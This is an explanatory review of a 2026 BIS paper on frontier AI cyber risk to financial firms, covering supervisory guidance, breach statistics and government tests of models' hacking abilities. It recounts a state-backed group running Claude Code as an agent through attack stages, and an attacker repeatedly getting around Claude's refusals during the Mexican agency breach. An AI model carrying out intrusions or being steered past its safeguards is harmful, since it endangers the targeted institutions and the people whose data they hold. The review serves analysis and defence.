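# The BIS paper of September 2026 on frontier AI cyber threats to finance

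## The September 2026 paper, its publisher and the terms it uses

*When machines attack* (2026) is a paper by Juan Carlos Crisanto, Adrien Currat and Jeffery Yong on the threat that the most capable AI models pose to the computer systems of banks, insurers and other financial firms, and on how public authorities have responded. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves central banks, published it on 9 September 2026. It is number 28 in the Occasional Papers of the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), the part of the BIS that supports financial supervisors (the public authorities that oversee financial firms).

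Its thesis is that frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, can now find weaknesses in software, turn them into working attacks and carry out multi-step intrusions with little human help. Banks therefore have less time to fix their systems before someone breaks in, and because many of them depend on the same suppliers, a problem at one supplier can affect many firms. The same models can also help defenders. The paper recommends that supervisors get firms to carry out established security practices much faster, rather than write separate cyber rules for AI.

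Crisanto and colleagues reviewed tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, statements from the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, industry figures on breaches, and letters, speeches and warnings from authorities in eleven jurisdictions. They ran no experiments of their own. Much of their conclusion depends on the older rules already being good enough. Near the end they write, "Financial authorities do not have to start from a blank page". Judging that claim requires knowing what the authorities had written before 2026.

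### The publisher and the paper's standing

The BIS is a bank whose customers are central banks. It was founded in 1930, first to handle reparations from the First World War, and the central banks of 63 jurisdictions now own it. According to the Bank of Botswana, its mission is to support central banks in pursuing monetary and financial stability, foster cooperation among them and act as their bank. This work includes research and policy analysis, but the BIS does not supervise commercial banks and has no power to give them orders.

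The FSI is sometimes confused with the bodies that write international financial standards, because several of them also work from the BIS's premises in Basel. One is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors best known for its rules on how much capital banks must hold. According to the BIS's *About the FSI*, the institute has existed since 1998 to help supervisors worldwide improve and strengthen their financial systems. It does this by supporting the authorities that have to put global standards into practice, and does not write standards itself. The FSI scheduled a two-day event on AI and cyber resilience in the financial sector for September 2026, a week after the paper came out.

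Crisanto, one of the three authors, is the FSI's deputy chairman and was seconded to the Basel Committee's secretariat in 2012–13, according to the *Upcoming Events* page of ASIFMA, an Asian securities-industry association. In 2023 Crisanto also co-wrote an FSI survey of how regulators approach banks' cyber security.

The institute has close ties to the authorities it writes about. Its advisory board includes Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve, Claudia Buch of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, Katharine Braddick of the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority and the governors of the central banks of Japan and South Africa. All of their institutions appear in the paper's table of official responses. The board usually meets once a year, and its listed tasks are to advise on the institute's goals and programme, not to vet papers. Still, the institute's purpose is to help supervisors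 apply existing standards, and it has found that they are right to do so. That does not make the finding wrong, but it is a reason to check it against the standards themselves.

The paper is not binding on supervisors or banks, so any influence it has comes from persuading the supervisors who read it. It carries a notice that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of the BIS, its member central banks or the standard-setting bodies in Basel.

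Headlines can easily obscure this distinction. On 20 July 2026 the BIS published a different, shorter document on the same subject, *A Mythos moment?*, number 129 in its series of Bulletins. The trade publication Central Banking ended the headline of its article on the Bulletin, *Frontier AI poses new cyber risks*, with the words "BIS study". A report that "the BIS" has warned about frontier AI may therefore refer to the July Bulletin or the September paper, and neither is a BIS rule.

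### Basic terms, in one example

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that an attacker could use. For example, several hundred banks might let their staff log in from home through the same make of remote-access device, and the device's software might contain a mistake that could let an outsider in. The vulnerability does no harm until someone develops an exploit, a method that reliably turns the weakness into access or damage. This distinction is important in the paper because earlier AI models could already find vulnerabilities, while the models of 2026 proved much better at producing exploits.

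The mistake is a zero-day vulnerability as long as neither the maker of the device nor the public knows about it. Once the maker finds out, it can write a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability. Each bank then has to install the patch, normally after checking that it will not break something else. The remediation window is the time a defender has to check and install the patch before attackers can exploit the vulnerability.

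A broadly similar real case followed a month after the paper, though the published account does not mention banks. Greig (2026) reported in *CISA warns of new Ivanti bug being exploited* that the security firm Volexity began investigating suspicious activity on 5 October and traced it to a remote-access device from the software company Ivanti. Attackers had been abusing the device since 3 October. Its owner had installed every available patch, but the patches gave no protection because the attackers were using three zero-day exploits. Ivanti released patches for two of the flaws on 13 October and was still working on the third. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave federal civilian agencies three days, until 16 October, to install one of the patches.

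The first victim therefore had no remediation window, because the first patch came ten days after the first known abuse. For everyone else with the same device, the length of the window is unknown and depended on how soon attackers got to them. Products of this kind repeatedly cause trouble. In *Exploitation of vulnerabilities affecting Citrix NetScaler ADC and Citrix NetScaler Gateway*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to deal promptly with a set of flaws, including two that attackers were already exploiting, in another company's network products. Zero-days get most of the attention, but Crisanto and colleagues note that weak log-in protection and known but unpatched vulnerabilities remain the leading causes of breaches.

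The banks in the example bought the faulty software, which exposed them to third-party risk, the risk of depending on outside suppliers such as cloud, software or AI companies. They also share a concentration risk because they all bought the same product, so one flaw exposes all of them in the same week and they are all waiting for the same supplier to fix it. The July BIS Bulletin describes banks, payment systems and other market infrastructures as dependent on long chains of proprietary and open-source software and of outside suppliers, so a bank may not know that a vulnerable component is in its systems. The September paper adds sovereign access risk, the danger that a foreign government's decision cuts a firm off from technology it relies on.

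Operational resilience is the ability to keep critical services running through a disruption and to restore them quickly. A bank shows it if attackers get in but customers can still pay their rent that afternoon. This is a different aim from keeping attackers out, and a bank with strong defences can still fall into confusion the first time they fail if it hasn't rehearsed a fallback. Most of the older guidance is about resilience in this sense, which is one reason Crisanto and colleagues think it carries over to new kinds of attack.

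### Rules and guidance before 2026

In Annex A.4, Crisanto and colleagues compare guidance from three international bodies: the Financial Stability Board, the Basel Committee and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. The main text has one sentence on guidance for payment and market infrastructures and one on the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. Only the EU act binds firms directly. The other texts come from bodies that cannot legislate, so a bank has to follow them only where its own country's authorities have turned them into rules.

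The fullest of them dates from 31 March 2021, when the Basel Committee (2021) issued seven principles for operational resilience together with revised principles on operational risk. The current version of the text, *Operational resilience* (Basel Committee, 2026), defines operational resilience as "the ability of a bank to deliver critical operations through disruption" and states that a bank "should assume that disruptions will occur". Critical operations are those whose failure would matter to the bank's survival or to its role in the financial system.

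The board of directors should approve the bank's approach to resilience and set a tolerance for disruption, the level of disruption the bank is willing to accept across a range of severe but plausible scenarios. If the bank could not stay within that tolerance, the board should ensure that the bank's policies address the shortfall. Senior managers should provide the money, staff and technology needed, and report to the board promptly, particularly when a serious deficiency could affect a critical operation.

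Much of the bank-wide work is knowing what depends on what. The bank should identify its critical operations and map the people, technology, processes, information and facilities behind each, including those that belong to suppliers. A bank that had done this properly would know on the first morning which critical operations ran through the faulty remote-access device. Before signing with a supplier, the bank should check that the supplier is at least as resilient as the bank needs to be. It should also have a plan for leaving, such as finding a substitute or bringing the service back in-house. It should rehearse its continuity plans, keep unalterable offline backups of critical data, and learn from incidents at other firms as well as its own.

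The Basel Committee's 2021 resilience principles are guidelines, which supplement the standards that its members have agreed to implement in full for internationally active banks. The Committee checks whether countries have adopted its standards, but this programme does not cover the guidelines. Nor do the assessments of national financial sectors that use the Committee's core principles for banking supervision. A country that never acted on the 2021 text would therefore not fail any international test. In February 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) gathered its guidelines and sound practices into a single section of its website, at first as a draft for consultation, to make them easier to find and use, but this did not make them standards.

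The companion text is also a set of guidelines. Its principles cover the management of operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems or from outside events. The Basel Committee first issued them in 2003 and revised them in 2011 after the financial crisis. *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021) aligned them with newer capital rules and updated the parts on information technology and on change management, the process by which a bank approves and controls changes to its systems. Under the principles, boards should approve the framework for operational risk and senior managers should put it into effect.

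Crisanto and colleagues take the two 2021 texts together to mean that banks should have a documented technology policy covering patch management, access controls, the sharing of threat intelligence and regular testing. This is a fair summary, but it can suggest that the resilience principles cover patching in more detail than they do. The principles give access controls, identity management and the protection of critical information as examples of security measures, and set no deadline for installing patches. Under the principles, banks should also use change management to assess how a change might affect critical operations. Because a patch is a change, a bank that follows the guidance carefully has a reason to take its time installing one, which is in tension with calls for banks to apply the same principles faster.

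In 2025 the Basel Committee added principles for the sound management of third-party risk. The draft contained 12 principles and held the board of directors ultimately responsible for overseeing arrangements with suppliers, as Digital Watch's *Basel Committee of banking regulators proposes principles to reduce risk* reported. According to Annex A.4, the Committee now asks banks to keep a register of suppliers that records how critical each one is, how easily the bank could replace it and how much it adds to concentration risk. Contracts should say who is responsible for security, require the supplier to report incidents, and give the bank rights to information and audit. For critical suppliers, the bank should align its recovery plans with theirs and, where appropriate, test them jointly. Like the 2021 texts, these principles are for supervisors and banks to apply and are not law.

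The Financial Stability Board (FSB) covers similar ground, starting from the point where an attack has succeeded. Martin (2026) explained in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that the G20 created the board after the 2008 financial crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders. The FSB's *Effective Practices for Cyber Incident Response and Recovery*, from October 2020, is a toolkit of 49 practices that run from planning and analysis to restoring systems and learning from the event. Under the toolkit, a firm's directors should set clear and achievable objectives for response and recovery and assess whether the firm is meeting them, while senior managers put the supporting policies, procedures and controls in place. The FSB offered the practices as options rather than as a standard, so they don't bind firms or supervisors. The Basel Committee nevertheless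 refers banks to the toolkit for detailed examples.

Payment systems, clearing houses and securities depositories have had their own guidance on cyber resilience since June 2016. Two bodies, together known as CPMI-IOSCO, issued it: the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, a committee of central bankers at the BIS, and the International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings together securities regulators. Under the guidance, boards should approve a cyber resilience framework and answer for how well it works. Operators should be able to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption and complete the day's settlement by the end of that day, but they should use judgement where a quick restart might spread the damage. These deadlines are much more exact than anything in the Basel resilience principles, but they cover recovery, not patching. The guidance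 explains how to meet the two bodies' 2012 principles for market infrastructures, and it binds an operator only through the national authorities that apply those principles.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU regulation that has applied since 17 January 2025. It binds banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms in every member state without needing national legislation. A firm's management body is ultimately responsible for its technology risk and must approve and oversee the arrangements for managing it. Firms must report major incidents to their supervisor, test their systems regularly and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Firms that the authorities select must also undergo tests, usually at least every three years, in which specialists imitate real attackers. European authorities also directly oversee the technology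 suppliers they designate as critical to the financial sector. An EU supervisor who wants banks to move faster can therefore cite legal duties, while supervisors elsewhere may have only national guidance.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors was the last to issue guidance, publishing an application paper in early 2026. Application papers explain existing principles without adding requirements. In this one, the association advises insurers to set a maximum acceptable level of disruption, keep an up-to-date inventory of critical services and supplier links, and have patch management in place.

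Some of the guidance in Annex A.4 is newer than these texts. Crisanto and colleagues put the FSB's 2020 toolkit in the same column as a consultation report on the responsible adoption of AI, which the FSB issued in June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced the model that set off the official response. The column's controls on AI agents, such as human approval for high-impact actions and the means to halt an agent, come from that consultation. Its one line on the speed of repair, that patching should keep pace as AI shortens the time attackers need, comes from there too. The older guidance on governance, suppliers and recovery is detailed and supports the claim that authorities had a foundation to build on, but the annex relies on a proposal that was three months old when the paper appeared for how fast a bank should patch.

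## Before April 2026: how attackers used ordinary AI models

Much of the evidence on real attacks in *When machines attack* dates from before April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and set off the official response. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studies users of Claude models whom Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The attacker who used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies was active until mid-February 2026. The *2026 Global Threat Report* from CrowdStrike, a US security firm, covers 2025. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, a US telecoms company, covers incidents between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025.

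All of this predates the models released from April onwards, so it cannot show how those models affected the number, speed or success of attacks. It does describe what attackers were already doing with AI that anyone could buy, and how far behind organisations already were with their patches.

### What banned users asked Claude to do

Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators identified the users. The study covers 832 of the accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity that year. Guru and colleagues, who wrote the study for Anthropic, chose accounts with enough detail about the user's activity to classify it.

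They classified it with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE compiles from real attacks. Its two main levels are tactics and techniques. A tactic is a stage of an attack, defined by the attacker's goal at that point, such as getting into a network or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that goal. The same trick can belong to different stages depending on its purpose. A phishing message counts as initial access if the sender wants a foothold in the network, and may count as credential access if the sender wants a password.

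Guru and colleagues summarised what each account's user had done, extracted the separate actions from each summary and matched each action to an entry in the catalogue. They found 13,873 observed actions across 482 techniques and all 14 stages. An annex to *When machines attack* gives each stage's share of the total.

| Stage | What the attacker is trying to do | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information about the target | 7.84% |
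| Resource development | Prepare tools and infrastructure | 13.27% |
| Initial access | Get into the network | 7.42% |
| Execution | Run malicious code | 8.7% |
| Persistence | Keep access after restarts or password changes | 6.38% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain higher-level permissions | 2.36% |
| Defence impairment | Stop defenders from seeing the attack | 16.17% |
| Credential access | Steal account names and passwords | 6.03% |
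| Discovery | Learn how the internal network is laid out | 7.27% |
| Lateral movement | Move to other machines in the network | 0.7% |
| Collection | Gather the data worth taking | 9.45% |
| Command and control | Direct the compromised machines from outside | 8.86% |
| Exfiltration | Get the data out | 2.78% |
| Impact | Alter, interrupt or destroy systems and data | 2.78% |

Crisanto and colleagues call the largest stage "defence impairment" and describe it as an attempt to compromise security controls. That name is a little misleading. Anthropic calls the same 16% "defense evasion", which includes hiding from security software as well as sabotaging it. Hiding was the more common request, with 64.7% of the 832 accounts using Claude to disguise files or code and 54.9% using it to weaken or disable defences.

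The shares are also percentages of actions, not attackers. Lateral movement, which means moving through a network after breaking into it, made up only 0.7% of the actions, but 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for it at least once. Most of these people used AI to prepare their attacks: 560 accounts (67.3%) used Claude to write malware, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter version of the study.

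Most of the malware was of familiar kinds. Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of the same data for Verizon's report, which compared the techniques with those of existing malware. In the median case, 55 known examples already used the same technique. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. This fits the view that AI was making established methods cheaper and easier to use, but it is not independent support for Anthropic's study, because both analyses draw on Anthropic's accounts.

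Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three elements: how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how serious the actual or possible consequences were. Traditional risk formulas multiply such elements, so a zero for any of them makes the score zero. With addition, a user who has built working malware still scores above zero even if nobody has found a victim. The drawback is that the score measures how worrying a case looks and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

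The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second. Crisanto and colleagues write in a footnote that this rise reflects how new AI capabilities have made sophisticated attacks easier to carry out. Guru and colleagues are more cautious and acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, although they also saw more users asking for help with work inside a victim's network.

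Attackers' underlying behaviour changed only modestly between the two halves of the year. Their use of Claude to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and to automate data theft by 6.2%, while their use of it to develop tools fell by 12% and for phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues call this a "subtle directional shift". The most common techniques hardly changed, and the median attacker account used 16 techniques in each half.

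There is better evidence that AI narrowed the gap between skilled and unskilled attackers. The least skilled users in the sample used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues suggest that five years earlier, using 16 techniques might have pointed to a well-funded and experienced team. Technical skill was also only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28). Still, asking a model for help with a technique is easier than using that technique successfully against a defended network, and the study does not measure success across the sample.

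One case in the study, very different from the rest, was an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported disrupting in November 2025. A state-sponsored group had attacked governments and critical infrastructure in several countries. The group used 30 techniques and got the maximum risk score of 100, though dozens of medium-risk users used at least as many techniques. It had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that let the agent carry out successive stages of an attack. The agent ran commands, exploited vulnerabilities, stole log-in details and made tactical decisions, and people stepped in only at a few key moments.

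MITRE ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of orchestration, so an analyst who only counted techniques would have missed what made the group dangerous. Crisanto and colleagues agree with Anthropic that the catalogue should be updated to cover it. The campaign is also a reason not to date autonomous attacks from the release of Mythos Preview, because a well-resourced group had already used a commercially available model as an AI agent to do most of the work.

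The sample is seriously limited as evidence about attackers in general because it includes only people who used Claude, were caught by Anthropic and left enough traces to classify. It leaves out people who used another company's model or ran an open-weight model on their own machines. It therefore cannot show what proportion of cyber attacks involve AI. Shares within a selected sample also cannot establish that the number of attackers using AI is growing, although Guru and colleagues list this among their findings. The low figures for phishing are unreliable too. *When machines attack* warns in its annex that they may reflect which accounts Anthropic detected, and that AI-assisted phishing may be much more common.

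### The breach of the Mexican agencies

Crisanto and colleagues use one breach as their case study of AI in a real attack. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data. The data included tax and voter records, government employees' log-in details and civil registry files, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The details come from Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up that investigated the breach.

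The attacker relied on two commercial AI products, Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. With their help, one person could process information from hundreds of servers, which would normally take a team of analysts. Studying an unfamiliar system and fitting an attack to it took hours instead of days or weeks. But a person directed the operation throughout, unlike the autonomous espionage campaign, and got into several of the agencies manually. Claude also refused some requests and asked for evidence that the work was authorised, and the attacker repeatedly had to find ways around this.

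Many of the weaknesses were ordinary ones that the agencies could have closed by installing patches, changing passwords and keys regularly, dividing their networks into separate parts and monitoring individual machines for signs of intrusion. This case is the strongest older evidence for the BIS paper's view that established security practices still work against attackers who use AI. But it is only one case, and because the agencies had left basic gaps open, it doesn't show how the same attacker would have done against a well-defended bank.

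Published accounts differ on some basic facts. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* counted ten agencies and a financial institution. Live Science attributed the breach to a small group, whereas Crisanto and colleagues describe one person. Gambit published a first post on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April, and its revisions may explain some of the differences.

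The number of victims is also unclear. Crisanto and colleagues write that the data related to "up to 195 million individuals", but Mexico has only about 130 million people. Claims Journal refers to 195 million taxpayer records, which is more plausible, since a tax authority's files can include companies, people who have died and duplicates.

A sentence in the main text of *When machines attack* has a more serious problem. Just after pointing readers to the Mexican case, Crisanto and colleagues write that, "more broadly", Claude Code carried out an estimated 75% of the remote hacking activity, which reads as if one product carried out three-quarters of all remote hacking. The only source they cite is Gambit's technical report, *The AI-assisted breach of Mexico's government infrastructure*. The figure therefore describes activity in this one campaign, and "more broadly" is a mistake. It also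 doesn't measure Claude Code's share of the damage in that campaign, since the attacker got into several agencies manually.

According to the same sentence, an entry-level subscription to Claude Code costs around $20 a month. That is the lowest price for the product, and this attacker may have paid more.

### How fast intruders moved in 2025

Crisanto and colleagues cite CrowdStrike to show that the threat was growing across many victims, writing that "AI-enabled attacks increased by 89%" in 2025. CrowdStrike actually counted attacks by groups that use AI, and found 89% more in 2025 than in 2024. This is a looser measure, because those groups may carry out some attacks without AI. The total could also rise because more groups took up AI, even if none became more active. The confusion began with CrowdStrike (2026), which put "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%" in the headline of its press release.

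The groups used AI in real operations. One with links to Russia deployed malware that used a language model to collect documents. A criminal group used AI to write scripts for stealing passwords and erasing evidence, and a North Korean group used it to invent personas so that it could get more of its people inside companies. Overall, CrowdStrike describes attackers as using AI to speed up and improve techniques they already had.

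The other CrowdStrike figure in the BIS paper is the average breakout time, which was 29 minutes in 2025. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine they enter to another one in the same network. The average covers criminal groups and leaves out state-backed ones. CrowdStrike calls it a 65% increase in speed over 2024. Speed is the inverse of time, so the 2024 average must have been 1.65 times as long:

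29 minutes × 1.65 = 47.85 minutes, or about 48 minutes.

This matches the 48 minutes that CrowdStrike (2025) gave for 2024. Breakout time therefore fell by about 40%. Reading the 65% as a fall in time would wrongly put the 2024 figure at 83 minutes.

It is hard to say how much of the change is due to AI. The average fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024. ChatGPT only came out at the end of November 2022, so chatbots can hardly explain the first drop. The 2025 drop was the largest in proportion, though not in minutes (19, against 22 in 2023). One would expect a sharper proportional drop if AI had begun to make a difference, and CrowdStrike attributes some of the drop to AI. But the average does not separate intrusions that involved AI from those that did not.

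Intruders might also be getting faster for other reasons. CrowdStrike found no malware in 82% of its detections in 2025, up from 51% in 2020. Intruders increasingly log in with real accounts and use the victim's own administrative tools, which saves time and attracts less attention. In one of the fastest cases in the report, a criminal group persuaded an employee of a US law firm to give it access to a computer, and started trying to copy files out within about four minutes. The group used legitimate software, but CrowdStrike's staff noticed the intrusion before the copying was complete.

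Breakout time starts when an attacker is already inside, so it determines how quickly a bank must detect and contain an intrusion, not how long it has to install a patch (the remediation window). CrowdStrike's vulnerability figures are more relevant to patching. The number of zero-day vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before public disclosure rose by 42% in 2025, and in several cases groups linked to China exploited newly disclosed flaws within days. The CrowdStrike press release also misreports this increase, stating that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before disclosure.

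### Unpatched flaws and stolen passwords

Verizon draws on a broader range of cases than CrowdStrike because it collects them from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and security firms. Its 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. For the first time in the report's 19 years, attackers most often got in by exploiting vulnerabilities. Breaches that began this way made up 31% of the total, up from 20% a year earlier, while those that began with stolen or guessed log-in details fell from 22% to 13%. These percentages exclude breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access.

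The share of breaches that began with stolen credentials fell partly because Verizon changed its method. It added a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker uses an invented story to manipulate someone in a live exchange, such as a call to an IT help desk. Under the old method, the share would have been 16%. Attackers also use stolen credentials later in an attack, and 39% of breaches involved them at some point.

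The rise in exploited vulnerabilities may also partly reflect a change in how Verizon collected its data. This time it collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. A single flaw in a widely used product can give such a campaign hundreds of victims, so including more of these campaigns could have raised the share. Computer Weekly reported that Verizon's data also lean towards North America.

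In finance and insurance, exploited vulnerabilities have a much smaller lead over other causes. They began 22% of the sector's breaches, compared with 20% for phishing and 15% for credential abuse, according to the summary of Verizon's report. Third parties were involved in 34% of the sector's breaches, compared with 48% overall. A bank supervisor who relied on the overall figures would overestimate the importance of patching relative to phishing, and might overestimate how often suppliers are involved.

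The abstract of *When machines attack* links frontier models to this trend. Crisanto and colleagues write that the models "materially increase the likelihood of breach" and that unpatched software is becoming the main way in for attackers in many incidents. If the claim about unpatched software refers to Verizon's finding, the latest frontier models cannot explain it, because the data predate them, as Verizon (2026) noted in its press release. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers attribute the rise more to organisations' growing inability to keep up with patching than to AI, though they expect new models to make the problem worse.

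Verizon's evidence on patching covers more than 13,000 organisations and concentrates on the flaws in a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Verizon calls these critical vulnerabilities. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the ones they had, down from 38% in 2024. They left 16% unfixed, up from 12%, and fixed the rest on some machines but not others. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

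A heavier workload explains much of the decline. The median organisation had 16 of these vulnerabilities to fix in 2025, up from 11 the year before. In a separate dataset that counts every affected machine, the number of cases rose from 296 million to 527 million. Defenders fixed 63.7 million cases before the flaws entered the government catalogue, up 30% from 48.9 million, but this was a smaller share of the total, 12% instead of 17%.

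Many of the flaws attackers used were old. Of 991 vulnerabilities in the catalogue that attackers had recently exploited, Verizon classed nearly half as under persistent attack, with activity on 96% of days on average. Only 20% of that group first entered the public register of vulnerabilities in 2024 or 2025. Organisations had about two years or more to patch the rest. A shorter window for fixing flaws makes little difference to one that a bank has left open for two years, and clearing the backlog would remove a good deal of risk.

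New flaws are harder to fix quickly. In every year from 2022 to 2025, 60% to 70% of cases were still open a week after detection, regardless of how many there were or how well organised the defenders were. Verizon suggests this may be close to a practical limit with current resources, and advises organisations to choose carefully which flaws to fix first. If the limit is real, banks will need to add staff or automate the work to patch within days, because tighter deadlines from supervisors would not be enough on their own.

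## April to July 2026: what the new models could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and let only selected organisations use it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April. By mid-May officials in several countries had met banks to assess the risks, and the White House was considering rules on the release of new models, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026).

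The new models stood out for their skill at producing exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes this skill as Anthropic's greatest concern in its internal testing and one of its main reasons for restricting access. Few people can write exploits, so defenders have often had weeks to install a patch before anyone could attack the flaw it fixed.

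In one of Anthropic's own experiments, its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to write working exploits for flaws it had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages, and succeeded only twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded in another 29 attempts. Firefox's developers had already patched the flaws. Anthropic built the model and ran the test, so the results from outside the company carry more weight.

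### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested both models in two ways. One was a set of 95 capture-the-flag tests, in which a model must exploit a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden token. The tests have four levels of difficulty, and before April 2025 no model could complete the expert level. *A Mythos moment?*, a BIS Bulletin published in July by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), reports that in 2026 GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% at that level and Mythos Preview 68.6%.

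AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from 13 April, reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview. Its later score was lower, for unclear reasons. The difference between those two scores is larger than the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was the better model. Both scores are for an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI later received a newer version and first published results for it in May.

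Capture-the-flag tests check one skill at a time, but an intruder has to link many steps together, so AISI also used two simulated networks, called cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network. The model must move from machine to machine, stealing log-in details, until it reaches a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" has only seven steps, but each involves more work. The model must get from an office network into the control system of a simulated power plant and disrupt the cooling. *When machines attack* says this would take an expert around 15 hours.

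In April the early version of Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It never finished "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so this failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

The newer version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (13 May). The product's name had not changed, so a supervisor who tracked only new releases would have missed the improvement.

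GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and did not finish "Cooling Tower". The September paper wrongly attributes these results to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for selected organisations that refuses fewer security-related requests. AISI names GPT-5.5, as does the July BIS Bulletin. The error makes the results look like those of a restricted product, but the public could already use GPT-5.5, though with safeguards.

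Ten attempts each are too few to rank the models. If two equally good models made ten attempts each at "The Last Ones" and succeeded nine times in total, the split would be six to three or more uneven about 37% of the time. The "Cooling Tower" results also favour Mythos Preview, but only by three successes to none. However, AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the units in which a model's input and output are measured), and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit, so it would probably have done better with a higher one.

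The ranges were easier to attack than a real network. The model started with access to the network and was explicitly told to attack. There were no active defenders or defensive tools, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The networks also contained fewer machines, users and files than a real company's. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A large bank would therefore learn little of what it wants to know from these results, though a small supplier to the bank may be closer to what AISI simulated. AISI planned to build harder ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response.

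In July AISI ran the same kinds of test on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. The best matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on the narrow tasks and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the ranges. AISI estimated that it was four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. None finished "The Last Ones"; they stalled at step 11.

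### How fast the models were improving

AISI also tracks progress with a measure called a time horizon. AISI estimates how long each of its narrow tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year:

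- with a doubling time of 8 months, 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8
- with a doubling time of 4.7 months, 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

A 16-minute horizon would therefore grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

Crisanto and colleagues correctly cite the 4.7-month estimate as evidence of recent acceleration, but it predates both new models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than the trend predicted. AISI does not know whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

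The BIS paper also infers from the figure that the time needed to complete difficult tasks is dropping and that defenders will have less time to patch. This inference is doubtful because a time horizon measures how long the tasks would take a person, not how quickly the model finishes them. It cannot by itself show that the time available for patching is shrinking.

The estimate has other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It had also nearly run out of tasks hard enough to measure these models. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five.

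Even so, the trend before April looks fairly solid. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth by a factor of 5.3 to 7.6 a year. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit that tests models on software engineering instead of hacking.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

The most detailed public test of exploit-writing is ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities. University researchers designed it, with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The tasks cover ordinary programs and software libraries (520 tasks), the V8 component that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser (185), and the core of the Linux operating system (193).

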